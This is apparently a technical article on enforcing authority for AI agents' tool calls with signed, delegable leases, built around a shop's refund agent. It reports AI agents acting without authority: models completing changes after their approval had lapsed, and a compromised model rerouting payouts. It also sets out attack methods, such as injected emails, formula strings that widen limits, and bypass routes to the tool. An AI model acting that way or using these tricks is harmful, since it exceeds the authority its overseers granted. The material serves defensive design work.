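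Most of these checks use well-tested cryptography or compare two numbers. The capability check is new, and Niyikiza acknowledges in the draft that a gateway that performs it incorrectly provides no containment.

A child's limit is at least as strict as its parent's if the parent's limit allows every value the child's allows. The gateway can't try every value, so it compares the rules as written. This is easy for the payment agent's lease because order 4417 is one of the parent's eleven orders, 38.50 is below 100, and the currency and reason are identical.

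The parent lease requires an amount above 0. If the support agent's program leaves `min_inclusive` out of the child lease, the default allows 0 and the gateway rejects the lease. The child can drop a whole tool, but for each tool it keeps, it must limit exactly the same arguments as the parent. If it dropped `reason`, it would permit a call without a reason, which the parent forbids.

Three harder cases come from the March version of the draft.

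Adding a folder to a path prefix narrows a rule only if the asterisk after it can match across slashes. In Niyikiza's March draft the asterisk stopped at a slash, so `/refunds/*` didn't cover files inside `/refunds/2026/`. The draft still treated the longer prefix as narrower, so the gateway had to accept a child lease for `/refunds/2026/*` that could reach files its parent's `/refunds/*` couldn't. The draft called its comparison rules sound, meaning that they never accept a wider limit. It also reported that an automated search had found no counterexamples with up to eight constraints and eight values, but that search covered only rules about sets, not patterns.

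A prefix also needs a clear end, or `/refunds` will match `/refunds-archive`. Asor's format enforces this for permission names, so `crm.*` covers `crm.read` but not `crmx.read`. However, its `prefix` limit for argument values compares plain text, so an issuer should write `/refunds/` with the final slash.

The draft requires a child lease's exclusion list to contain everything on the parent's. Suppose the parent allows refunds on any order except 4413 and 4419, and the child allows any order except 4413. The child's list is shorter, so it would permit a refund on order 4419, which the parent forbids. Lists of permitted orders work the opposite way, since the child's list must be a subset of the parent's. A programmer who applies that subset check to both kinds of list will wrongly accept this child lease.

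**An added "or".** The March draft allowed limits written as formulas, and a child could add a condition to its parent's formula. If the parent's formula is `amount <= 100`, the child could contain:

```
(amount <= 100) && true || amount <= 385
```

The parent's formula is still there at the start, so a simple check passes. But `&&` ("and") groups before `||` ("or"), so the formula accepts any amount that satisfies either side, including $385. The draft's own example raises a limit of $10,000 to $1 million. Its remedy was to require brackets around every added condition:

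```
(amount <= 100) && (true || amount <= 385)
```

Now the amount must be at most 100 whatever the added condition contains. The draft told gateways to confirm the brackets by counting them. The count must skip quoted text, or an attacker can hide brackets there:

```
(amount <= 100) && ("(" != "") || (amount <= 385 && ")" != "")
```

A counter that includes the quoted brackets treats the text after `&&` as a single bracketed condition, but the formula language parses it as two conditions joined by "or" and accepts $385. A team that adds formulas back to the June draft as an extension will face the same problem.

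### Safe children that the gateway rejects

The June draft also rejects some child leases that are plainly narrower than their parents. If the parent allows any order except 4413, the support agent can't derive a lease for exactly order 4417. If the parent allows amounts up to $100, a child that lists $20 and $38.50 as the permitted amounts also fails. These leases fail because the draft has rules only for certain pairs of constraint types, and the gateway must reject every other pair.

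The March draft accepted a child's `not` constraint only if it was identical to the parent's, and explained why. If a parent forbids the values a and b, and its child forbids a, b and c, the child is stricter. But to confirm this, the gateway would have to run the comparison inside the `not` in reverse, and different gateways might implement that differently.

It seems better for the gateway to wrongly reject a child lease than to wrongly accept one, because a wrong rejection means somebody has to request a new lease, while a wrong acceptance may give an attacker authority that nobody granted. An issuer that expects handovers can avoid some of these rejections by listing the permitted orders instead of the forbidden ones, since a child lease for one exact order is valid under such a list.

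As a safeguard that takes little extra work, the shop can test each call against every lease in the chain, as Biscuit does with its blocks. The draft requires testing only against the last lease. If the child lease is narrower than its parent, the extra tests change nothing, because any call within the child's limits is also within the parent's. If a bug in the comparison code lets a broader child through, the parent's $100 limit still stops a $385 refund.

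### A child lease for $385

At 10:05 the gateway receives a chain in which the child's maximum is 385 instead of 38.5. A misplaced decimal point could cause this as easily as an attack could. Which check fails depends on who made the lease.

If the payment agent edited the number in its own lease, the support agent's signature would no longer match. If it wrote a new lease and signed it with its own key, the signature wouldn't verify under the support agent's key. If it derived a further lease from its own, the signature would be correct, but the depth would be 2 and the maximum is 1. Even if the maximum depth were higher, the lease would fail because 385 is more than the parent's 38.50.

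The most dangerous version is one that the support agent signs, perhaps after reading the attacker's email. The signer, depth, lifetime, link and proof all pass, and only the capability check fails, because the parent lease allows at most $100. A gateway that verified every signature but tested the call only against the last lease would pay the $385. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), another IETF draft, likewise requires the verifier to check every link for widened permissions, not only the last.

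Even if the customer should get only $38.50, no check on the chain would stop the support agent from signing a child lease for $95 on order 4417, because its own lease allows that amount.

### Budgets and recipients

The shop added an audience and a budget of five calls to the refund lease. Niyikiza's algorithm doesn't carry such extra claims from parent to child, so the gateway should read both from the first lease, which only the issuer can write.

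The gateway should also count every call in the chain against the first lease's identifier. The depth limit restricts a chain's length but not the number of child leases, so the support agent could derive fifty leases at depth 1, even for its own key. If the gateway kept a separate count for each child, every new lease would allow five more refunds.

The draft also doesn't restrict who can receive a child lease. The support agent can put any public key in `cnf`, including one from an attacker's email. If the attacker can reach the gateway, they could then call it directly and use the lease until it expires. The draft leaves each deployment to work out who owns a key. For the shop, the simplest solution is to keep a list of its agents' keys at the gateway and have the gateway reject a lease for any other key.

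### Madden's objection

Niyikiza announced the June draft on the IETF's OAuth mailing list on 15 June 2026. Neil Madden (2026) objected there the same day, asking what prevents an agent at the end of the chain from replaying a parent token to an agent further up. When the holder of a macaroon adds a caveat and passes it on, the recipient doesn't get the earlier tag and so can't recover the broader version. With Niyikiza's tokens, the gateway needs the whole chain, so the payment agent receives a complete and valid copy of the lease for all eleven orders.

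Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that parents stay valid on purpose, because a coordinating agent often derives several narrower leases for different helpers and still needs its own. The payment agent can't use its copy of the parent, because anyone who presents the parent by itself must sign a proof with the support agent's key. Niyikiza conceded that the tokens lack macaroons' protection against going back from a narrower token to its parent, and promised to add that comparison to the draft's security section.

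This answers the objection for a gateway that requires proofs, provided each agent can sign only with its own key. If both agents run in one process and use the same credential wallet, the payment agent may be able to get a signature under the support agent's key and use the broader lease. The March draft required different keys for agents that delegate and agents that call tools, but the June draft only recommends this. The answer also doesn't cover an agent that accepts leases from other agents as evidence of their authority, unless that agent requires a proof too.

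The recipient of a macaroon can't recover an earlier, less restricted version of it, but a thief who copies the macaroon can use it without a key. For agents, copying seems the more likely problem, so key-bound leases are probably the better choice.

With either method, the support agent can still refund any of the eleven orders after the handover. If the aim is to limit the agent that reads customers' emails, that agent should receive the narrow lease rather than hand it out.

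The version of 15 June is still the current one, so the promised comparison is missing.

### Other designs for handing over a lease

Suresh and Gao's AgentCap avoids the comparison problem by requiring a child lease to have the same action and resource as its parent. The child's budget can't be larger, its expiry can't be later, and it must allow fewer further handovers. The gateway only has to check that two fields match the parent's and compare three numbers. AgentCap also restricts who can receive a lease, for example through a policy that lets a supervisor delegate to a worker, and the lease works only within the same session. But the support agent couldn't limit the payment agent to order 4417 or to $38.50, because the token has no field for either limit.

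Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol builds on Biscuit. Each agent that passes on a token adds a signed block listing the recipient, the narrower permissions and a reason for the handover. The verifier rejects a block that lacks a reason, but it can't check whether a stated reason is true. Budgets in these tokens are upper limits, and the verifier doesn't keep a running total of use, so the surrounding software has to.

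In Prakash's tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attacks, 100 runs of each of six types. Plain signed JWTs stopped four of the types. They missed handovers beyond the permitted depth and handovers with no reason, because plain JWTs have no rule about either. The checks are deterministic, so the result is closer to six passed tests than to 600. None of the six types involved a limit that only looks narrower, like the added "or". The speed measurements are more informative. Verifying a token after five handovers took less than a millisecond, and the token was about 2.4 KB.

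*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses a central monitor instead of signed tokens. The monitor keeps a table of permissions and checks every action and handover. Each permission has a purpose, data labels, operations, destinations (called sinks) and a remaining delegation depth. Purposes are paths, so an agent with the purpose `contract.summarize` can give a helper `contract.summarize/format` but not an unrelated purpose. If an injected instruction leads the agent to add an outside web address to the helper's destinations, the monitor refuses the handover before the helper acts.

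Two open models under attack proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every one. In a separate study of longer conversations, the leak rate fell from 0.844 to 0.20, and the agents still completed every task. Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks through a permitted destination that outsiders can see. For example, a code-review agent that may post public comments can put a secret in one. The prototype has no expiry times, so its permissions aren't yet leases.

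Asor's draft, written for the IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE), is the closest to Niyikiza's and aims to converge with it. It uses the same depth and parent-hash claims, and a child may limit arguments that its parent left unrestricted. Its algorithm requires the first token to verify under a trusted root key, but later tokens need only a valid signature, and it doesn't specify whose. If a gateway accepted any valid signature, someone who copied the support agent's lease could compute its hash and write a child for their own key. An implementer should add Niyikiza's signer rule. The drafts also differ on `del_max_depth`, where a value of 1 permits one handover under Niyikiza's rules and none under Asor's.

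| Design | How the verifier prevents widening | Can it express order 4417, at most $38.50? | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niyikiza | Compares each limit with the parent's | Yes | Draft with a reference implementation; formal checking unfinished |
| Suresh and Gao | Requires the same action and resource | No | Tested prototype |
| Prakash | Runs the checks in every block | The amount, yes; the order needs a custom rule | Tested prototype |
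| Tran-Truong and colleagues | Compares sets in a central table | No field for the amount | Tested prototype |
| Asor | Compares each limit with the parent's | Yes | Draft |

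## Where lease validation sits in the enforcement pipeline

At 10:12 the support agent's call to refund $60 on order 4412 passed every check on its lease, but the gateway can't issue the refund on that basis alone. The finance team may have changed the rules since 10:00, another call may be taking the last permitted refund, or the payment system may time out after sending the money. A lease's text is fixed when the issuer signs it, so the gateway has to get information about these events from other sources.

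### One refund from proposal to payment

The refund goes through eight stages:

1. **Normalise the call.** The gateway turns the agent's message into one fixed description of the action, including the tool, order, amount, currency and reason.
2. **Verify the lease.** The gateway checks the lease and the proof against that description.
3. **Apply current policy.** If the finance team lowered the refund limit to $50 at 10:10, the gateway refuses the $60, although the lease still allows it.
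4. **Reserve budget.** The gateway marks one of the five calls as taken.
5. **Seek approval if needed.** The manager sees the fixed description from stage 1.
6. **Attach the real credential.** The gateway adds the payment system's API key, which the agent has never had.
7. **Execute.** The gateway sends the refund to the payment system.
8. **Record the outcome.** The gateway stored its decision before sending the refund, and now adds the result.

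Normalising comes first because every later stage must work on the same action. Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, a reference design for companies that run agents, requires the software to freeze the complete request, authorise it and then execute that same request. DPoP, OAuth's proof-of-possession standard, covers only the request's method and web address, so it wouldn't reveal a change to an amount elsewhere in the request.

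In the sample code from InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation*, the gateway checks the hash of an infrastructure plan and queues a job. A separate program later picks up the job and applies whatever is in a fixed directory, which may not be the plan the gateway checked. The article describes the code as a demonstration and acknowledges that nothing binds the approved hash to what runs.

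Other swaps cause different problems. If the gateway reserved budget before verifying the lease, anyone who could reach it could use up all five refunds with five forged calls. If it asked for approval before verifying the lease, they could flood the manager with requests. If it attached the credential before the manager answered, a live payment key might sit in memory for half an hour. If it issued the refund before reserving budget, a crash between the two steps would leave that refund uncounted in the budget.

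Whether to reserve budget before or after approval is more debatable. If the budget is reserved first, a request the manager ignores holds a slot until it times out. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, avoids this by checking that the charge fits but taking nothing while a call waits. Once the call is ready, it makes the charge permanent and then runs the tool. However, a refund the manager approves may then fail because another call has taken the last slot. With five calls and one manager, reserving first with a ten-minute timeout seems better. A system with many unanswered requests should probably use Agenra's order.

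A pass at one stage shouldn't make up for a failure at another, whatever order the stages run in. In *Agent libOS*, a runtime for long-lived agents, a person's approval can't replace a missing permission, and unspent budget doesn't authorise anything. When the approval arrives, the runtime returns to the original operation and rechecks the agent, resource, arguments and target. If the lease expires at 11:00 and the manager approves the refund at 11:05, the refund should fail.

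The policy stage can also be much stricter. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026), an individual draft that expires on 16 October 2026, puts a hash of the policy in each permission. The gateway rejects the permission as soon as the policy changes. This prevents outdated rules from being applied, but even fixing a typo in the policy would invalidate every permission in use.

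### What common frameworks check by default

The three codebases in Mellafe Zuvic's audit limit an agent's tools but don't authorise argument values by default, so a call goes almost straight from stage 1 to stage 7:

- **LangChain/LangGraph** looks up the tool by name, usually checks the format of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably stop the call. They can also add human approval, which is off by default.
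- **LlamaIndex** checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the model gets a "not found" message and nobody gets a security alert.
- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit** limits the permitted actions and relies on a restricted API key. Within those limits it forwards the model's choice of customer, amount, price, quantity and redirect address.

Mellafe Zuvic presents the missing check as a design gap that developers have to fill, not a vulnerability in the products. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may have further checks.

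In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain's normal path changed the shop's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, as a compromised model had proposed. ScopeGate refused the identical call. Its decision has five stages, ending in a default denial for anything that hasn't passed the other four:

```
decide(call, context, policy):
  1. scope:          deny if the policy doesn't list the tool
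  2. authorisation:  deny if a restricted argument has a value
                     that isn't on its list
  3. money:          for payments and refunds, deny unless the amount
                     is a finite number from 0 to the ceiling
  4. idempotency:    deny if the tool requires an idempotency key
                     and the trusted context has none
  5. default deny:   allow only if every stage passed;
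                     deny on any error
```

(An idempotency key is a reference number that stays the same across retries.)

ScopeGate belongs at the policy stage and doesn't replace a lease. Its procedure has no expiry time, holder key or count of earlier calls. It also checks only the arguments that the policy restricts, so a new `destination` argument would get through unless the tool's own schema rejected it.

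### Every route to the tool

These checks are useless if the agent can reach the payment system another way. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a prototype that checks permissions again at the point of effect, lists common ways to bypass them: a second name for the same tool, a direct call through a software library, a browser, a shell command, a remote agent, and failure-recovery code. When a fault in its test suite opens one such path, the action goes through immediately, even though all the cryptographic checks on the normal path still work.

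The best defence is to keep the payment key where only the gateway can use it. A support agent with a shell can still send a request to the payment system, but the request will have no valid key. In *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), the model likewise proposes actions but never receives credentials for the database or the payment system.

Old keys are the weak point, as in the PocketOS incident, where an agent found a credential that worked in production. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks agents' tool calls, doesn't track which keys an agent still has from earlier tasks. An agent given an email token for one task may still have it when an attacker takes control during the next. A shop that introduces a gateway should therefore replace every key the agent has ever had. It should also test whether the agent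 can cause a refund by any means, not only whether the refund tool is behind the gateway.

### Where to put the enforcement point

| Placement | What it can check | How a call might avoid it | What stops if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's software | Tool and arguments | Other code in the process skips or alters the check | That agent |
| Local proxy | Tool and arguments in traffic sent to it | A direct connection | Agents that use that proxy |
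| Central gateway | The same, with one budget for all agents | A protocol or address that doesn't go through it | All agents behind it |
| The service itself | The call and the current data | Direct access to the service's database | Agents' use of that service |

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate inside the agent's software and considers the first three placements equally secure, provided all calls with side effects pass through it and the model can't influence the policy. Michalak insists on a separate process, because a compromised agent could alter a check running in its own process. Whether a separate process is necessary depends on what the agent can do. A support agent that can only write tool calls can't edit the code around it, so a check in the same process may be enough. A coding agent with a shell might be able to edit that code, so its check has to run somewhere the shell can't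 reach.

The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft described as a public preview in April 2026, sits between an MCP client and the tool servers. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions, checks each call against written rules before it runs, and inspects the reply. When Microsoft tested safety instructions in the prompt without outside enforcement, more than a quarter of 45 adversarial prompts led to a policy violation.

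The toolkit's policy engine keeps no state between requests, so Microsoft says it can run as a local proxy, behind a load balancer or in a serverless function. This makes it easy to add more copies, but the engine can't keep a running total of refunds, so a shop that uses it needs a separate, shared record of the budget.

Cloudflare's model has two enforcement points, one in the harness (the program that runs the agent) and one in the network. The harness can distinguish reads from updates and check arguments. Network enforcement can usually check only a connection's destination, unless a trusted component decrypts the traffic, but it also covers programs that the agent starts. If the agent bypasses the harness, the network can still block the connection. Cloudflare presents this as a reference architecture, and some parts have no standard yet.

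AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends a central gateway that denies by default. It also points to an Amazon product that evaluates rules at the gateway, outside the model's reasoning.

A check in the service itself has the best information, because it can compare the request with the service's data at the moment of the change. Michalak suggests this placement for payments and medical records, with the rule "no receipt, no action", under which the service refuses any agent request without signed evidence of an enforcement decision. But the shop can't add code to its payment provider, so its best choice is probably a central gateway with sole use of the payment key, along with a network rule that blocks the agent's direct connections.

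### Two refunds and one remaining call

By 10:41 the shop has made four refunds under the lease. The support agent's program is handling two conversations in parallel and sends two refund calls at once, one for $45 on order 4414 and one for $80 on order 4418. The calls reach different copies of the gateway, A and B. Each call on its own is within the lease's limits and has a valid proof, but the lease allows only one more refund.

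| Step | If each gateway reads the count, then writes it | If each gateway uses one conditional update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 4 | A changes 4 to 5 |
| 2 | B reads 4 | B finds 5 and changes nothing |
| 3 | A writes 5 and pays $45 | A pays $45 |
| 4 | B writes 5 and pays $80 | B refuses the call |
| Result | Six refunds, although the count is 5 | Five refunds |

A shared database isn't enough to prevent the sixth refund. The comparison and the change have to be one atomic operation, meaning that no other operation can come between them. *Agent libOS* makes the same distinction between a preliminary check, which finds that a call would fit but sets nothing aside, and a reservation, which does. In a database, the reservation could look like this:

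```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE lease_budget SET calls_taken = calls_taken + 1
  WHERE lease_id = '01a2310c-0100-7c3e-9b41-5f0d8e6a7b21'
    AND calls_taken < 5;
UPDATE order_refunds SET total = total + 45
  WHERE order_id = 4414 AND total + 45 <= 100;
-- If either update changed no row, undo both and deny the call.
COMMIT;
```

The other update fixes a gap in the lease. The shop meant to allow at most $100 per order, but the lease's `range` rule applies to each call separately, so the agent could refund $100 on order 4414 five times. Chen's design likewise counts a refund split into five parts as one exposure, so the parts don't each get their own budget. The `order_refunds` table also covers refunds made under other leases, which no single lease could do.

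If the payment system definitely rejects the $45 refund, perhaps because the card no longer exists, the gateway can release the slot and let the $80 refund go ahead. If the payment system doesn't respond, the gateway has to keep the slot, because the $45 may already have been refunded.

### Retries and crashes

When a reply gets lost, an agent often tries again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome uncertain each time. The models proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58% of the runs with a lost reply. These rates apply only when the outcome is uncertain, but networks lose replies often enough for repeated actions to matter.

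Single-use tokens don't solve the problem. The issuer sees a new request, signs a new token, and the customer gets a second refund. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, stores a record for each combination of an action and the user's confirmation of it, so a repeated request finds the existing record. Each permitted use then moves through three states:

1. **Issued:** the use is available.
2. **Prepared:** one caller has taken it with an atomic update, and the system has created its idempotency key.
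3. **Committed:** the tool has returned a receipt with the same key.

CapLease calculates the key from the record's identifier, the use number and the tool's name, because a model that replans or a program that restarts might otherwise generate a new one. If a reply gets lost, CapLease resumes the prepared use and sends the same key. A payment system that recognises the key returns the earlier result without paying again. If the payment system ignores keys, CapLease still limits how many uses it starts but can't guarantee only one payment for each. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records worked equally well in the CapLease tests, so a team doesn't need a new token format for this.

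The system also has to recognise that two calls are equivalent, even if the amount is 60 in one and 60.00 in the other. With rules written for each tool, the share of equivalent calls it failed to recognise fell from 13.9% to 0.9%.

A crash raises the same question without an agent asking to retry. Before *Agent libOS* contacts an outside service, it stores what it is about to do and reserves the permission and budget. It checks the authority and the target again immediately before sending. After a restart, it has three cases to deal with:

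- If it finds no stored intention, it never sent the action.
- If it finds an intention and can establish that sending never began, it discards the intention and releases the reservation.
- If sending may have begun, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't send the action again. It can ask the service for a receipt if the connection to that service supports this.

A timeout does not prove that nothing happened. In the third case, a failed refund may keep its slot, and an employee may have to look it up. CapLease's automatic retry is more convenient, but it is safe only if the payment system recognises the key.

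### When the facts change after approval

Suppose the manager approves the $60 refund at 10:30, and a minute later the customer's bank reverses the original payment. The lease and the approval are still valid, but issuing the refund would now return the customer's money twice.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published and fixed security flaws of this general kind from three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval never covered what the product executed, for example because the screen hid some of a command's arguments. In the other five, something changed between approval and execution. For example, one user approved running a script, and the product ran it after somebody had rewritten its contents. Santos-Grueiro also found that LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands toolkit run approved calls without rereading the approval rules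 or the outside state.

Relying on the model to notice that its authority has lapsed isn't safe. In tests where the instructions allowed a change only while its approval and conditions still held, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed the task without authority in 30 of 36 runs when nothing told it they had lapsed. It still did so in 22 runs when it had a tool for looking up the current status, and in none when the system sent it a notice. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool far more, and its count fell from 25 runs without the tool to 2 with it, so the tool's effect depends heavily on the model.

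Agents that use a browser are especially exposed because a page can change during the seconds a model spends choosing its next click, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains. A check immediately before the click shortens that gap but doesn't remove it. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that combining rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools reduced the share of runs with such flaws only from 12% to 8%.

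Chen's remedy is to put a hash of the data behind the decision into the token. For the refund, that data could be the order's price, payment status and earlier refunds. Before executing, the system rereads the data and recalculates the hash. The bank's reversal changes the payment status, so the hashes differ and the token fails.

If the hash covers the whole order record, even a corrected delivery address will block the refund. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with version numbers, which change after a harmless audit note as well as after a failed validation. It compares checking version numbers with testing the relevant facts at the moment of the write. The shop could test that the customer has paid, the bank hasn't reversed the payment, and earlier refunds plus this one total at most $100. This blocks fewer legitimate refunds, but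 somebody has to think of every relevant fact in advance.

Approvals also have to match the facts. Suppose the manager approves a refund, the customer corrects the damage report, and the manager approves the new version, then withdraws that approval. A gateway that separately checks for any live approval and any approval of the current report will pay the refund, because the first approval is still live and the second matches the current report. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to satisfy every condition.

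The result of a correct check can be out of date a millisecond later, unless the service checks and makes the change in one atomic operation. When approvals and data are in different services, Santos-Grueiro's approval service issues a short-lived permit for one exact action on one version of the data, and the data service uses up the permit as it makes the change. An unused permit stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval. The shop's payment provider supports neither method, so the gateway can only check just before sending and accept a small risk that the result is already out of date when the provider acts.

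### When to fail closed

The gateway should deny a refund when it can't verify the lease, read the current policy, reach the budget record or store its decision. It should also treat a missing policy as a failed check. Microsoft's toolkit denies a call if an error occurs during evaluation, but it allows every call if no policies are loaded. The dashboard can still show an agent without policies as "governed". For production, Microsoft recommends strict mode, which denies anything without an explicit rule.

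If the system fails closed and the budget database is down for an hour, no agent can make a refund and customers wait. Michalak's draft lets a gateway continue with stored copies of keys and revocation data if it marks its records as "degraded", but also recommends an option to deny everything. Denial seems right for refunds, because a late refund is easier to fix than a wrong one and an employee can make urgent refunds by hand. An operator might accept stored data for an agent that looks up opening hours. For an agent that restarts failed servers, denial could prolong an outage, so the operator needs a tested way for a person to take over.

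Slow checks have a similar effect, because teams start bypassing them. For this reason, InfoQ's article sets a target of less than 100 milliseconds for a policy decision.

The wording of a refusal involves another trade-off, between helping the agent recover and keeping the policy secret. In Xu and colleagues' tests on 100 tasks under attack, the number completed safely rose from 9 to 37 when refusals included structured feedback, and to 55 when the agents used the reason to replan. Subramanian and Sengupta advise giving every refusal the same wording, which would protect the policy but lose this benefit. A gateway could reasonably report that the budget is used up, since an attacker learns little from that, and withhold the details of its fraud rules.

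### What the audit record must contain

For the refund at 10:12, the gateway might store this before it sends anything:

```json
{
  "decision_id": "d-20261201-0412",
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:12:01Z",
  "on_behalf_of": "support-manager",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "task": "ticket-8821",
  "lease_id": "01a2310c-0100-7c3e-9b41-5f0d8e6a7b21",
  "tool": "urn:example:shop:issue_refund:v2",
  "arguments": { "order_id": 4412, "amount": 60,
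                 "currency": "USD", "reason": "damaged_item" },
  "policy_hash": "sha256:...",
  "decision": "allow",
  "calls_taken_before": 0,
  "calls_taken_after": 1,
  "idempotency_key": "...",
  "previous_record_hash": "sha256:..."
}
```

Michalak requires the gateway to sign and store such a record before it forwards a permitted call, so that a crash can't leave a payment without one. Refusals also need a record that includes the reason. A later entry with the same `decision_id` should give the call's outcome as succeeded, failed or unknown. Microsoft warns that its toolkit's log shows what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but doesn't verify the result in the outside system.

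The policy hash lets an investigator find the rules that applied at the time. Cloudflare's list of fields also includes the component that made the decision, what the call actually reached and, where available, how much data came back. The record has to come from the enforcement points, because an attacker who influences the model can also influence the model's account of what it did.

Michalak stores only a hash of the arguments, which keeps personal data out of the log. For refunds, the hash gives little secrecy, since anyone could try all eleven orders with every amount up to $100 until the hash matched. Hashing also makes investigations harder. Storing the values and restricting who can read them seems better here.

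Each record also contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old record breaks the chain. But an administrator who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate all the hashes. To detect that, the shop can regularly send the latest hash to a system that the administrator doesn't control.

### Harms within a valid lease

The undeserved $90 refund on order 4415 still passes all eight stages unless a rule requires evidence of damage or the manager looks at the case. The remedies are ordinary fraud controls, such as photographs, per-customer limits and a review of unusual refunds.

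Harmful combinations of permitted calls are harder to catch, and Microsoft's toolkit doesn't detect them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) attributes this gap to policy engines that evaluate each request independently and have no record of what the agent read earlier. The issuer can refuse dangerous combinations when it grants leases, but one task may legitimately need to read private data and send a message at different times.

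Cloudflare addresses this by removing permissions during the task. In its example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers and posts a summary. At the start, it is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed that the outside connections are closed. A ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, but the harness blocks the attempt. The agent can still post its summary, but only to one channel and only as a status and totals, with no free text. If the agent needs to contact support after reading the report, somebody has to authorise a new task.

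Free text is a problem in the shop too. ScopeGate doesn't restrict what an agent writes to a user, so a lease for refunds doesn't cover the support agent's replies to customers. An attacker could persuade the agent to include another customer's address in a reply. Preventing this requires checking outgoing messages or keeping the address from the agent.

Refunds can also add up across leases. Each lease allows at most $500, but fifty tickets could produce fifty leases and $25,000 in refunds within an hour. AWS recommends rate limits at both the gateway and the tool, and warns against treating them only as a way to save money. The shop should set an hourly limit on refunds across all leases, and the gateway should reserve each refund against that limit and the lease's own budget in the same transaction.

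## Choosing how long a lease lasts and ending it early

Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in a 1989 paper about file servers. A computer that keeps its own copy of a file has to know that the original hasn't changed. Under their scheme, the server had to ask the holder of a copy, for a fixed term, before letting anyone else write to the file. If the holder crashed and didn't answer, the server waited until the term ended and then allowed the write.

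A short term kept a crashed holder from delaying other users for long, but a longer term reduced the number of messages the server handled, because a holder still reading the file renewed less often. In the system studied, terms of around ten seconds gave most of that reduction.

Agents face the same trade-off, but Gray and Cheriton assumed that a faulty holder stops or loses contact. An agent under an attacker's influence keeps working and requests its next lease like any other agent. A short term therefore limits the harm only if the issuer can refuse the next lease.

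### What a shorter term buys

Suppose the support agent works for eight hours and always has a current lease. A thief copies a lease and the agent's private key, since the lease alone would fail the proof of possession. Suppose also that the thief can't get the lease renewed.

With 60-minute leases, the issuer signs 8 leases in the 8-hour shift, and a thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average. With 5-minute leases, the issuer signs 96 and the thief's average falls to 2.5 minutes. The number of leases multiplied by the thief's average time is always 240 minutes, half the shift, so halving the thief's time doubles the number of leases the issuer signs.

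Revocation, which means making a lease invalid before it expires, can shorten the thief's access if somebody notices the theft. If the lease's term is T and the revocation notice reaches the gateway a time d after the theft, the thief has access for d − d²/(2T) on average, provided d is no longer than T. The table assumes that the notice takes one minute to arrive, and compares a theft detected immediately with one detected after ten minutes.

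| Term | Leases in eight hours | Thief's average time, no notice | Noticed immediately | Noticed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 8 | 30 minutes | 59.5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 24 | 10 minutes | 58.5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 2.5 minutes | 54 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 960 | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |

If the shop notices a theft immediately and revokes the lease, an hour-long lease is almost as safe as a 5-minute one. If it takes ten minutes to notice, a 5-minute lease expires before the shop can revoke it. Revocation is pointless for a 30-second lease, which always expires first. Many thefts will go unnoticed, and then only the expiry time limits how long the thief can use the lease.

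Signing more leases takes little compute. A thousand agents with 5-minute leases need about three signatures a second, which one server can easily produce. Outages are a bigger problem. If the issuer is down for ten minutes, about one agent in six loses a 60-minute lease, but every agent loses a 5-minute one. Checking the evidence behind each lease also takes work, especially if a person has to approve it.

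For payments, a lease's budget matters more than its length. Five refund calls take a few seconds, so a thief with 2.5 minutes left on a lease can spend the whole budget as easily as one with 30. The refund lease's budget limits this loss to $500, however long the lease lasts. If the shop switched to 5-minute leases but left five calls in each, the most its agent could refund in a shift would rise from $4,000 to $48,000. With one call in each lease, a single theft would cost at most $100, but refunds over the shift could still reach $9,600. A shop that shortens its leases therefore also has to cut the budget in each one and rely on its hourly limit across all leases to control the total.

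### Terms that designers have proposed

AgentCap issues the token after the agent has proposed the exact payment, so the 30 seconds that Suresh and Gao allow for a single money transfer only have to cover the time it takes the token to get from the policy engine to the tool. Thirty seconds would be too short for a task in which the model has to read, think and then act, since one of those steps could outlast the lease.

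Niyikiza's upper bound of 90 days is a limit for software to enforce, not a suggested term. A thief who stole a 90-day lease would have 45 days on average to use it. The March draft advises much shorter leases. In its examples, the first token lasts an hour and the one derived from it lasts half an hour.

Parkinson and colleagues tie the term to how much the permission can change. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and changing settings 9, and the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight. An agent can therefore read for 60 minutes and write for 20. It also pays for every minute that it has extra authority, whether or not it uses it:

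```
cost per minute = s × (h1 × w1 + h2 × w2 + ...)
```

Each w is the weight of one permission. Each h starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Under the three-property rule, s is 1.5 when the session has one of the properties and 3 when it has two.

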